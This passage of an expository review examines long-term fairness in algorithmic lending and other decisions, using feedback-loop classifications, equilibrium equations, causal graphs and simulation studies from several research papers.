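With the original payoffs, trained decision-makers learned to give up some immediate gains to raise qualification rates later. Short-sighted decision-makers accepted more people at first and ended up with a less qualified population. This is good evidence that a learning program can discover such a strategy when the strategy works. But the researchers built the assumption that easy credit makes applicants less creditworthy into the payoffs, so the result isn't evidence that real applicants respond this way. A bank that deployed the trained policy would limit early loans because of that assumption, whether or not it held for the bank's own customers.

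Yin and colleagues intended one of their methods to learn on a live population without a simulator, and they prove limits on how much loss and unfairness it accumulates while it learns. The proof assumes that the population's changes have a particular linear form. To approximate that form in the experiments, they first trained a neural network on 100,000 data points sampled using random decisions, and no lender could collect such data from customers. They also write that nobody can truly validate such approaches without deploying them on real people, which may be "practically and ethically fraught".

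### Learning on real applicants

A decision-maker can try policies on the people affected instead of trusting an assumed rule. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), earlier learning methods for long-term fairness apply when the decision-maker either knows the dynamics or can explore at random while learning.

Rateike, Valera and Forré object to such learning in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, partly because the results arrive too slowly. Common data sets on reoffending follow people for two years, students take three to six years to graduate, and a loan can run for thirty years. Each change of policy also means that two people with the same record get different decisions depending on when they apply, which can erode trust. And a policy that accepts unfairness now to achieve fairness later harms people who may never benefit.

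*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which policies that explored at random didn't pull ahead of a fixed policy until round 50. If rounds were two years apart, pulling ahead would take a century.

Lee and colleagues note that exploration introduces chance into decisions, so two similar applicants can get different outcomes, which might violate European non-discrimination law in some cases. They think exploring may be unjustifiable or even illegal in criminal justice, employment and essential financial services. But a bank that assumes every rejected applicant would have defaulted is also making a choice, and that choice is hardest on groups about which the bank has little data. They still suggest exploring, and doing more of it where the bank is less certain. When tested on simulated data, as the other methods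 were, this improved some fairness measures without costing the bank anything.

The method of Valdrighi and colleagues requires overlap, meaning that people whom the bank might reject must have some chance of a loan. The bank could meet this requirement by accepting every safe applicant and holding a lottery among the doubtful ones. This would avoid refusing good applicants at random, which raises the strongest legal worry. But the lottery would still treat similar people differently, and some winners would default and end up worse off. It also wouldn't show what rejection does to safe applicants, since none of them would be rejected.

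Rateike and colleagues prefer to estimate the rules of change from historical records that follow people over time, and to calculate a policy before deploying it. This avoids experimenting on applicants, but it requires that the rules stay fixed and that the records be rich enough to identify them. The college in the example above would not have such records, because its fifty years of data all come from a single admission rule.

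### What simple models are good for

The developers of Google's toolkit don't claim that it resembles a real bank. Its *Environments* page warns that success in the gym doesn't guarantee success in the real world, and the FAQ states that the developers did not try to simulate every effect of a decision. They recommend using the toolkit to find "patterns or templates" that researchers might then look for in real settings, alongside real data and field tests. Srinivasan explains that the lending problem is kept so simple in order to isolate a single feedback loop.

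A simulation needs very little realism to test whether an auditor who sees only the recorded data would notice a problem. The programmer knows the true gap, and an audit that misses it in a simple simulation will probably also miss it in a more complicated one. For example, an audit that checks true positive rates only among accepted applicants fails this test whatever rules the simulated population follows.

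Choosing a policy is harder. Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* that two situations can have the same statistics but radically different dynamics. A fairness measure then gives the same result for both, even when they require opposite actions. They discuss a response by the social theorist Jon Elster, who argues that because nobody can reliably predict the consequences of an allocation rule, people should judge the procedure by whether it avoids known sources of bad decisions, such as prejudice, and then accept the results.

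Fazelpour and colleagues think this concedes too much. Even a careful procedure sometimes produces results that somebody ought to overrule, and deciding when to do so requires looking at outcomes. They propose judging a policy by the whole path of outcomes it produces, so the lending policies that left two groups far apart for 20 steps before reaching a fair end state would be judged on those 20 steps as well. Adding up the unfairness at each step would not be enough, because early unfairness may produce knowledge that makes later decisions fairer. They compare this to clinical trials, which expose some patients to harm so that doctors can treat later ones better. The comparison gives some support to experiments on loan applicants, though patients in a trial normally consent and applicants might not know that they are in an experiment.

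Fazelpour and colleagues say a good path should also be robust, meaning that it should turn out reasonably well under many conditions. In the lending example, a loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying leaves that person 1 point worse off on average, while a rejection could bring anything from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 2. A planner who wanted above all to avoid the worst case would make the loan, if the bank could afford it. The planner doesn't need to know the one correct response rule, but does need a list of plausible ones. Fazelpour and colleagues admit that there is no sharp line between reasonable and unreasonable possibilities, and they argue that choosing what to include in a model already involves moral judgement. They therefore want people with different perspectives to help build it.

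They quote Chouldechova and Roth, who call the predictions of most such models "brittle to the specific modeling assumptions made". This is compatible with their own defence of simple models, because a model too crude to guarantee an outcome can still help people understand qualitatively how a policy might affect the wider system and decide what to monitor after deployment. For instance, a bank that had seen the simulations of people who stop applying would know to count its applicants as well as its approvals, but it could not use those simulations to choose a threshold.

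### Evidence from the field

The best validation would be longitudinal evidence, collected from the same people over years. Valdrighi, Segal, Yin and their colleagues all tested their methods on simulated populations, and none reports checking a long-run forecast against what later happened to real applicants. The same is true of Eutopia. The Los Angeles test of predictive policing used real patrols but didn't test a long-run forecast either.

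Researchers could gather some of the missing evidence without an experiment. Suppose a bank lends to applicants with credit scores of 650 or more. Applicants who score 649 and 651 are very similar, but only the second group gets a loan. If three years later the first group averages 640 and the second 655, the loan probably raised scores near the threshold by about 13 points, after subtracting the initial 2-point gap. Researchers could make the same comparison for each demographic group and use the results in a simulation instead of the assumed score changes.

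Such a comparison gives little information about people far from the threshold, and it understates the effect of a loan if many rejected applicants borrow elsewhere. It also can't detect role-model effects or a general reluctance to apply, because these influence people on both sides of the threshold. To detect these effects, researchers would need to compare colleges or lenders that changed their rules at different times. To test a simulation's long-run forecast, they would have to publish the forecast before one of these rule changes and then wait several years.

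## What mathematical analysis adds, and what it assumes

Evidence on how people respond to decisions is scarce, so researchers who build simulations mostly have to invent the response, and their choices differ. *Closing the Loop* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that simulation-based remedies for long-term unfairness rest on "ad hoc models", so nobody can properly compare the assumptions or tell which part of a system causes the feedback. The paper offers a classification as a first step towards a general theory.

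Mathematical analysis can describe a decision as part of a chain. A person enters the process, has some real ability to succeed, shows certain features, and receives a prediction and then a decision. The outcome comes later and may be added to the training data. The decision can affect this chain at five points.

| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
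| Sampling | Who enters the process | Rejected people stop applying | Representation bias (the data don't match the population) |
| Individual | People's real ability to succeed | Training improves a job seeker's skills | Historical bias (past treatment has produced real differences) |
| Feature | What the decision-maker can see | A credit score rises, but the ability to repay doesn't | Measurement bias |
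| Model | The data for retraining | A bank learns only from the loans it made | Representation bias |
| Outcome | The result of the decision itself | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Measurement bias |

Pagan and colleagues sorted 24 papers into these classes, which makes it easier to see what each one leaves out. Some of the sorting is debatable. They list the lending model of Liu and colleagues as a feature loop, in which the score changes but the ability to repay does not. But in that model, a borrower with a lower score is also less likely to repay the next loan, so a default changes both. This matters in practice because recalibration can correct a misleading score but can't restore a borrower's lost ability to repay.

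The classification records where a decision acts, but not whether it helps or harms. Two simulations with the same loop can give opposite results.

### One equation and two opposite answers

In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Xueru Zhang, Ruibo Tu and colleagues analyse an individual loop. Let a be the share of a group that is qualified now, for example able to repay a loan. Let r be the chance that a qualified person is still qualified in the next round, and s the chance that an unqualified person has become qualified by then. The next round's share is

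a·r + (1 − a)·s

At an equilibrium, the share no longer changes, so a = a·r + (1 − a)·s. Collecting the terms in a gives a(1 − r + s) = s, and therefore

a = s / (1 − r + s)

The bank's decisions affect this result through r and s. Suppose r is 0.8 whatever the bank does, but an unqualified person's prospects depend on whether the bank accepts them. The bank then loosens its policy and accepts 50% of unqualified applicants instead of 20%.

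| Effect of acceptance on unqualified people | Chance of becoming qualified if accepted | Chance if rejected | Equilibrium when the bank accepts 20% of them | Equilibrium when it accepts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It helps them | 0.5 | 0.2 | 57% qualified | 64% qualified |
| It discourages effort | 0.1 | 0.4 | 63% qualified | 56% qualified |

For the first figure, s is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26, and 0.26/0.46 is about 57%. The others follow in the same way.

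Even repeated simulations of the first row alone would not reveal what happens in the second. The equation covers both rows and shows that they differ in whether acceptance raises or lowers an unqualified person's chance of becoming qualified. To predict the direction of the change, a bank needs to know only which of the two chances is larger, which is much easier to find out than their exact values.

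The equation also gives the speed of the change, because the distance from the equilibrium is multiplied by r − s in each round. In the first row, after the bank has loosened its policy, this factor is 0.45, so less than a tenth of the distance is left after three rounds. If instead 98% of qualified people stayed qualified and only 2% of unqualified people became qualified, the factor would be 0.96, and half the distance would remain after 17 rounds. With one decision a year, most of the people who applied at the start would never see the equilibrium.

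### How a fairness rule moves the equilibrium

A real bank's acceptance rates depend on how many people are qualified, so r and s change from round to round. Zhang, Tu and colleagues assume that the bank knows how likely each applicant is to be qualified and resets its thresholds every round to maximise immediate profit, with or without a fairness criterion. They prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the thresholds change smoothly with the qualified shares. There is only one if decisions affect people's later qualifications weakly enough.

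Where the equilibrium is unique, the analysis compares the long-run gap between two groups with and without each of two static fairness criteria. The result depends on why the groups differ. In one case, equally qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups, but members of one group find it harder to become or stay qualified. Both criteria then narrow the gap if acceptance helps people, and widen it if acceptance weakens their motivation.

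Fairness rules can change the gap in qualification rates a lot or very little. In one randomly generated example where acceptance helped, the gap was 61 percentage points with no rule, 49 under equality of opportunity and 36 under demographic parity. In an example where acceptance discouraged people, the rules widened the gap from 18 points to 21 under equality of opportunity and 28 under demographic parity. But in five of the nine examples where acceptance helped, demographic parity narrowed the gap by less than two points.

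In another case, the groups respond to decisions the same way, but unqualified people in one group tend to have lower scores. If acceptance helps, and a good loan earns enough compared with what a bad one loses, equality of opportunity always narrows the gap. Demographic parity may overshoot and leave the other group behind. It did so in five of nine examples, though never by more than 0.06 percentage points.

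Zhang, Tu and colleagues also prove that imposing either fairness criterion can create a gap in qualification between two groups. This happens when the groups would have ended up equally qualified without any rule but their scores are distributed differently.

No threshold can close some gaps between groups. In the row of the table where acceptance helps, the group ends up 50% qualified if the bank rejects every unqualified applicant and 71% qualified if it accepts them all. Suppose that in a second group, qualified people stay qualified with a chance of 0.6, and unqualified people become qualified with a chance of 0.3 if accepted and 0.1 if rejected. Depending on the bank's policy, this group's equilibrium can be anywhere from 20% to 43% qualified. The two ranges don't overlap, so no lending policy can make the groups equal. That would require changing the chances themselves, perhaps by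 offering training to people the bank accepts or rejects.

When the researchers applied the model to American credit scores, they assumed that accepting applicants helps them. They based this on research into group lending, which found that training and leadership within borrower groups can improve repayment. That research is reasonable support for the assumption when a lender provides such help, but weaker support when a bank only transfers the money.

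### Two models that disagree about demographic parity

Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, describe a world in which a perfectly accurate decision-maker shuts out one group completely. The protected group has 100 members, everyone else numbers 200, and there are 50 places. The 50 people with the highest scores are by definition the ones who would succeed, and the decision-maker accepts exactly those people. It therefore satisfies equality of opportunity. Each group's average score then changes:

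next average = 0.5 × current average + 5 × share of the group accepted

Suppose the protected group starts with an average of 1.0 and the others with 1.2. The decision-maker accepts about 13% of the protected group and 18% of the others. Acceptance raises the others' average by more, and by the third round the acceptance rates are 9% and 20%. Eventually the protected group's average falls to zero, and the others, who now get all 50 places, settle at 2.5.

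Demographic parity breaks this cycle by accepting one sixth (50/300) of each group. The difference between the groups' averages then halves in every round, and both averages settle at 5/3. Once the groups are identical, the decision-maker can pick the top 50 people overall and satisfy demographic parity without making any mistakes. The population average is also 5/3 when one group is shut out, so parity spreads the benefit of the 50 places differently without lowering the total score.

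This favorable result depends on the assumption that acceptance always does good. Until the groups' averages are equal, demographic parity requires the decision-maker to accept some people outside the top 50, who by definition fail. In the model, accepting them raises their group's average as much as accepting anyone else, so the overlending that worries Liu and colleagues can't do harm. Paaßen and colleagues call their model "not necessarily realistic" and claim only that accurate decisions keep groups unequal in some contexts.

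Raab and Liu (2021), in *Unintended Selection*, reach a different conclusion about parity. Their groups are isolated communities that are identical in everything except the share of people who are qualified at the start. People copy whichever members of their own community are doing better, as in the replicator dynamics that Yin and colleagues used. The bank applies one threshold to everyone, so being qualified pays equally well in every community. It follows that

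new odds of being qualified = old odds × (payoff to qualified people / payoff to unqualified people)

with the same multiplier in each community. If 60% of one community and 30% of another are qualified, the odds are 1.5 and 0.43, and one is 3.5 times the other. Multiplying both by the same number can't change that ratio. If the communities are equally large and the process stops when half of the population is qualified, they end up at about 65% and 35%, a gap as wide as the one they started with.

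The bank in this model satisfies equality of opportunity in every round. A bank that set a separate profit-maximising threshold for each community would violate both static criteria, yet all the communities would converge to the same qualification rate. Raab and Liu also designed a policy that keeps adjusting each community's threshold in response to the remaining gap, which closes the gap too. Near the stable equilibrium, this policy makes the bank stricter with the less qualified community, the opposite of what demographic parity usually requires. They point out that the bank could also lower everyone's threshold so that nobody loses a loan because of the adjustment.

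Stricter lending helps in the simulation because an unqualified person who gets a loan receives a payoff of 5.5, while a qualified person receives only 1.0. Easy loans therefore give people an incentive to stay unqualified. Under demographic parity, the less qualified community gets many loans and remains less qualified.

| Model | What acceptance does | Long-run effect of demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
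| Zhang, Tu and colleagues, if acceptance helps and groups differ in their response | Makes people more likely to be qualified later | Narrows the gap |
| The same, if acceptance discourages effort | Makes people less likely to be qualified later | Widens the gap |
| Paaßen and colleagues | Raises the group's average score | Closes the gap |
| Raab and Liu's simulation | Rewards unqualified people most, and others copy them | Leaves one community less qualified |

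Raab and Liu regard complete isolation as their weakest assumption. They expect that even fairly weak exchange between communities would eventually close the gap without any intervention, though they don't prove it.

The complaint about ad hoc models therefore applies to theorems too. Each of these papers uses its own invented model, and proving a result about a model does not make it realistic. But the proofs let a reader trace the disagreement over demographic parity to a few lines of algebra. Nobody has traced the disagreement between Google's lending simulation and Eutopia to its source in this way.

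### Drawing the assumptions

A common notation could also make simulations easier to compare. In *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) use causal graphs for this purpose, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Each variable's value is a function of random noise and the variables whose arrows point to it.

In the graph for the delayed-impact lending model, a person's group affects their credit score. Group and score affect both the bank's decision and whether the person would repay. The decision and the repayment together determine the bank's profit and the person's next score. To try a new lending policy, a researcher replaces only the function behind the decision. The function for the next score leaves a rejected applicant's score unchanged, so a sceptic who thinks that rejection harms people can replace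 that function instead.

Creager and colleagues used this to add a second decision-maker, a credit bureau that raises every score below 600 to 600. The change was meant to help the minority group without considering anyone's group membership. But when the bank's threshold for that group was below 600, the group's average outcome got worse, because the bank lent to people whose raised scores made them look safe but who were unlikely to repay.

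They also ran the lending model for several rounds with a deliberate error, using one repayment curve for both groups instead of a separate curve for each. The bank's profits hardly changed, but the groups' credit scores changed much more, especially when the error affected how people repaid and not only what the bank believed. A bank that checked its model of borrowers against its profits might therefore never notice an error that matters a great deal to them.

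A graph can also help a bank estimate the results of a new policy from its old records. Creager and colleagues' estimator starts with a model's predictions and corrects them using the results of actual loans. As in Valdrighi and colleagues' method, borrowers who had been unlikely to get a loan represent similar people whom the bank rejected. If the model predicts a profit of 0.2 units on loans to people with middling scores, but the few such loans that the bank made at random earned 0.1 on average, the correction lowers the estimate to 0.1. This estimator was more accurate than prediction alone, especially for low thresholds, where the old policy had produced few loans to learn from.

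With this method, the bank doesn't need to know the size of every effect in advance, but it does need a causal graph with the right arrows and an old policy that sometimes accepted people like those under consideration. The test used data from the lending model itself, so the graph was correct by construction. A real bank that leaves out an arrow is assuming that one variable has no direct effect on another, and its past lending records may not reveal whether that assumption is wrong.

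### Working backwards from a fair end state

The equilibrium formula can also be used to find the acceptance rates that would produce a chosen outcome. Suppose a bank wants each of two groups to end up 60% qualified, and r is 0.8 in both. Solving the formula for s gives 0.3. In group 1, unqualified people have a 0.5 chance of becoming qualified if accepted and 0.2 if rejected, so the bank has to accept a third of them. In group 2, the chances are 0.4 and 0.2, so it has to accept half.

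*Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* extends this idea to any number of score levels. Rateike and colleagues treat the population as a Markov chain, meaning that a person's next score depends only on the present situation. The lending policy and the rules for how scores change together determine the probability of moving from each score to every other. A computer then searches for a policy whose equilibrium is as profitable as possible while meeting the chosen fairness target.

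A theorem about Markov chains guarantees that the population reaches this equilibrium from any starting point if people can eventually get from every score to every other score and are not locked into a cycle of fixed length. A simple threshold can violate the first condition. In the delayed-impact model, somebody who falls below the threshold never moves again. To meet that condition, the bank would have to give people at every score some chance of a loan.

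Rateike and colleagues tested the method on real credit scores, divided into four levels, with invented rules for how scores change. Ten starting populations all converged to the same end state. The search can also show that no single policy can hold the population in the desired fair state. In that case, a bank that keeps changing its policy can't hold it there either, at least under the assumed rules. Simulating policies one at a time could suggest this but not prove it.

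The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and the researchers used simulation to study what happens in the meantime. They compared a policy that aimed for profit and equal true positive rates with one that aimed to make as many people as possible able to repay. When only accepted people's scores could change, the second policy was fairer for about 40 steps and then became highly unfair. A lender that compared the two after 30 steps and chose the fairer one would have chosen the policy that was less fair in the long term.

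The method also needs the rules of change to stay fixed. Rateike and colleagues consider this plausible over short periods, for example when a bureaucratic formula determines credit scores. But they acknowledge that few fairness data sets follow people over time, and that experts who supply the rules from their own knowledge may only confirm what they already believe.

### When a fairer policy costs the bank less

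Performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and co-authors introduced in 2020, is more general than any of these models. It treats the population as a function of the deployed model, so each model should be judged on the population that results from deploying it. The framework can represent any response, from higher scores to fewer applicants, but someone must specify that response before the framework can be used to forecast.

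On a fixed set of records, making a lending policy fairer usually lowers the bank's profit. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematical analysis to study when this trade-off disappears once each policy is applied to the population it has produced.

The bank in the earlier example earns 1 unit on a repaid loan, loses 4 on a default and breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. Lending to an applicant with a 79% chance would cost it 0.05 units on average. If the applicant repays and this raises their chance to 85%, the next loan has an expected profit of 0.25 units. If the applicant defaults, the bank refuses the next application and loses nothing more. Before the first loan, the expected profit from the second round is therefore 0.79 × 0.25, or about 0.2 units, compared with zero if the bank refuses the applicant at the start.

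Valdrighi and colleagues turn this into a theorem about how much weight a bank should give to fairness. They first use a measure they call Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, which depends only on how the worse-off group fares, for example on the higher of the groups' rejection rates. Suppose that accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves that person, on average, in a better state for the bank than rejection would. Then giving fairness little or no weight is a mistake, because some fairer policy is at least as good for both the bank and the worse-off group after the population has changed, and strictly better for one of them. For a profit-seeking bank, the condition holds whenever repaying a loan makes people more likely to repay the next one.

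If the aim is to equalise the two groups, the conclusion is weaker, because the bank can also close the gap by rejecting more people in the better-off group. The gain from one group must then outweigh the loss from the other, which it did not in simulations with American credit scores. The policy raised the threshold for white applicants from about 600 to 700, and the bank did best when it gave fairness no weight. Under the Rawlsian measure, lending to more Black applicants was beneficial. Depending on how many points a repayment added, the best-supported policies lowered the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to 620, 580 or 550 and left the threshold for white applicants unchanged.

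The comparison leaves out the first round, when the bank loses money on average by lending to applicants below the break-even point. This hardly matters for applicants just below that point. But suppose the bank lends to someone with a 70% chance of repaying, and repayment raises the chance to 85%. On average, the bank loses 0.5 units in the first round and gains 0.175 in the second. The theorem's measure includes only the gain, although the bank has lost 0.325 over the two rounds. It might recover the money in later rounds, but Valdrighi and colleagues analyse only one change in the population and leave longer periods to future work.

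They also found that a bank's figures can improve because borrowers are worse off. Suppose a bank wants to make accurate decisions, and an applicant has a 45% chance of repaying. Rejecting this applicant is a mistake 45% of the time. If the bank lends instead, and the applicant defaults and their chance of repaying falls to 20%, rejecting them next time is a mistake only 20% of the time. In a simulation where scores could fall but never rise, accuracy improved as Black applicants became less able to repay. There was no such improvement when the bank measured profit instead of accuracy.

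### The price of fairness over one round and many

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, ask how much profit a fairness rule can cost. Their rule limits the gap between the groups' average scores after the bank has made its loans, and they define

price of fairness = 1 − (profit of the best fair policy / profit of the best policy)

for the population where this figure is highest. A price of 0 means that fairness costs nothing, and a price of 1 means that it costs the bank all its profit.

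Over a single round, the price of fairness can be close to 1 even if the groups are almost identical. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might have the same average score, with ten people worth lending to in group A and none in group B. If the ten receive loans and repay them, group A's average rises, but nobody in group B can benefit from a loan. A rule that requires exactly equal averages therefore stops the bank from lending to anyone.

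Jabbari and Wang prove that the price can be very low over many rounds. Under an "investment" policy, the bank lends to people whose scores a loan would raise on average, even if it expects to lose money on them at first. In the lending example, this would add people whose chance of repaying is between two thirds and four fifths. Their scores drift up to the top of the scale, and lending to them is profitable from then on. If the early losses total 50 units and the bank later earns 10 units a round, the losses equal half of its earnings over ten rounds but only 5% over a hundred.

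The proof needs strong assumptions because a few early defaults can push a promising borrower to a score too low for another loan to make sense. In one version, everybody the bank might invest in must have a very small chance of defaulting. If group A's advantage is 10 points on a 100-point scale, and a constant in the proof equals 10, the limit on that chance is 1%. In the lending example, the people who would benefit from investment are the obvious reason for such a policy, but the theorem does not cover them because they default 20% to 33% of the time.

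The other version allows more defaults, but the bank has to observe many loans to each person before it adjusts that person's score. With a gain of 10 points for success, a loss of 20 for failure and 100 rounds, the formula requires about 690 loans per person in every round. The guarantee of a zero price also requires the fairness rule to allow a gap at least as large as the average score of people too risky for any loan. If they average 30 points out of 100, the rule has to allow a gap of at least 30 points.

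Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds, using a repayment curve that violates one of the proof's assumptions. The investment policy still narrowed the gap and earned more than a short-sighted bank or two banks that enforced fairness in every round. This suggests that the result holds more broadly than the theorem proves. It is also a good use of simulation, because the proof gives a reason to expect the result and the runs test whether it holds outside the proof's conditions.

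### Populations that never settle

Most of these theorems describe a population that has stopped changing, which may never happen. Suppose that, for the earlier group in which r is 0.8 and acceptance discourages effort, the bank accepts 20% of unqualified people when less than 60% of the group is qualified, and 50% when more than 60% is. At the 20% rate, the qualified share rises toward 63%. Once it passes 60%, the bank switches to the 50% rate and the share falls toward 56%, until it drops below 60% and the bank switches back. The share ends up alternating between 58.5% and 60.9%.

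If acceptance helps people, the same bank produces two equilibria. A group that starts at 55% settles at 57%, and one that starts at 62% settles at 64%, although both respond to decisions in the same way. A comparison of fairness rules based on a single equilibrium covers neither this example nor the first. Both examples use a sudden switch at 60% for simplicity, but a policy that changes smoothly and steeply around 60% can produce the same behaviour. In the first example, an equilibrium then exists near 60%, as Zhang, Tu and colleagues prove it must, but the population keeps jumping past it.

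They found such swings in their own simulations, which used records from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The simulated court jailed people with a high predicted risk, and they tried 125 combinations of rules for how jail affects later reoffending. When they assumed that jail makes people less likely to reoffend, which they consider the right case for this application, 29% of the combinations never settled. High reoffending led the court to jail more people, which lowered reoffending, so the court jailed fewer people and reoffending rose again. The share that oscillated was 12% when the court set a higher bar for jail and 36% when it set a lower one.

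Zhang, Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities in their model can be extremely hard to measure in practice, and that small changes in them can sometimes reverse a conclusion. Simple models can give some idea of how fast a system converges, as the factor r − s does, but a proof of convergence often doesn't include the speed. The urn model of policing has a definite end state, but would take thousands of years to approach it.

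An auditor can miss oscillation. In the COMPAS simulation, the population alternated between two states, so an auditor who checked the court's figures every second round would see the same numbers each time and conclude that nothing was changing.
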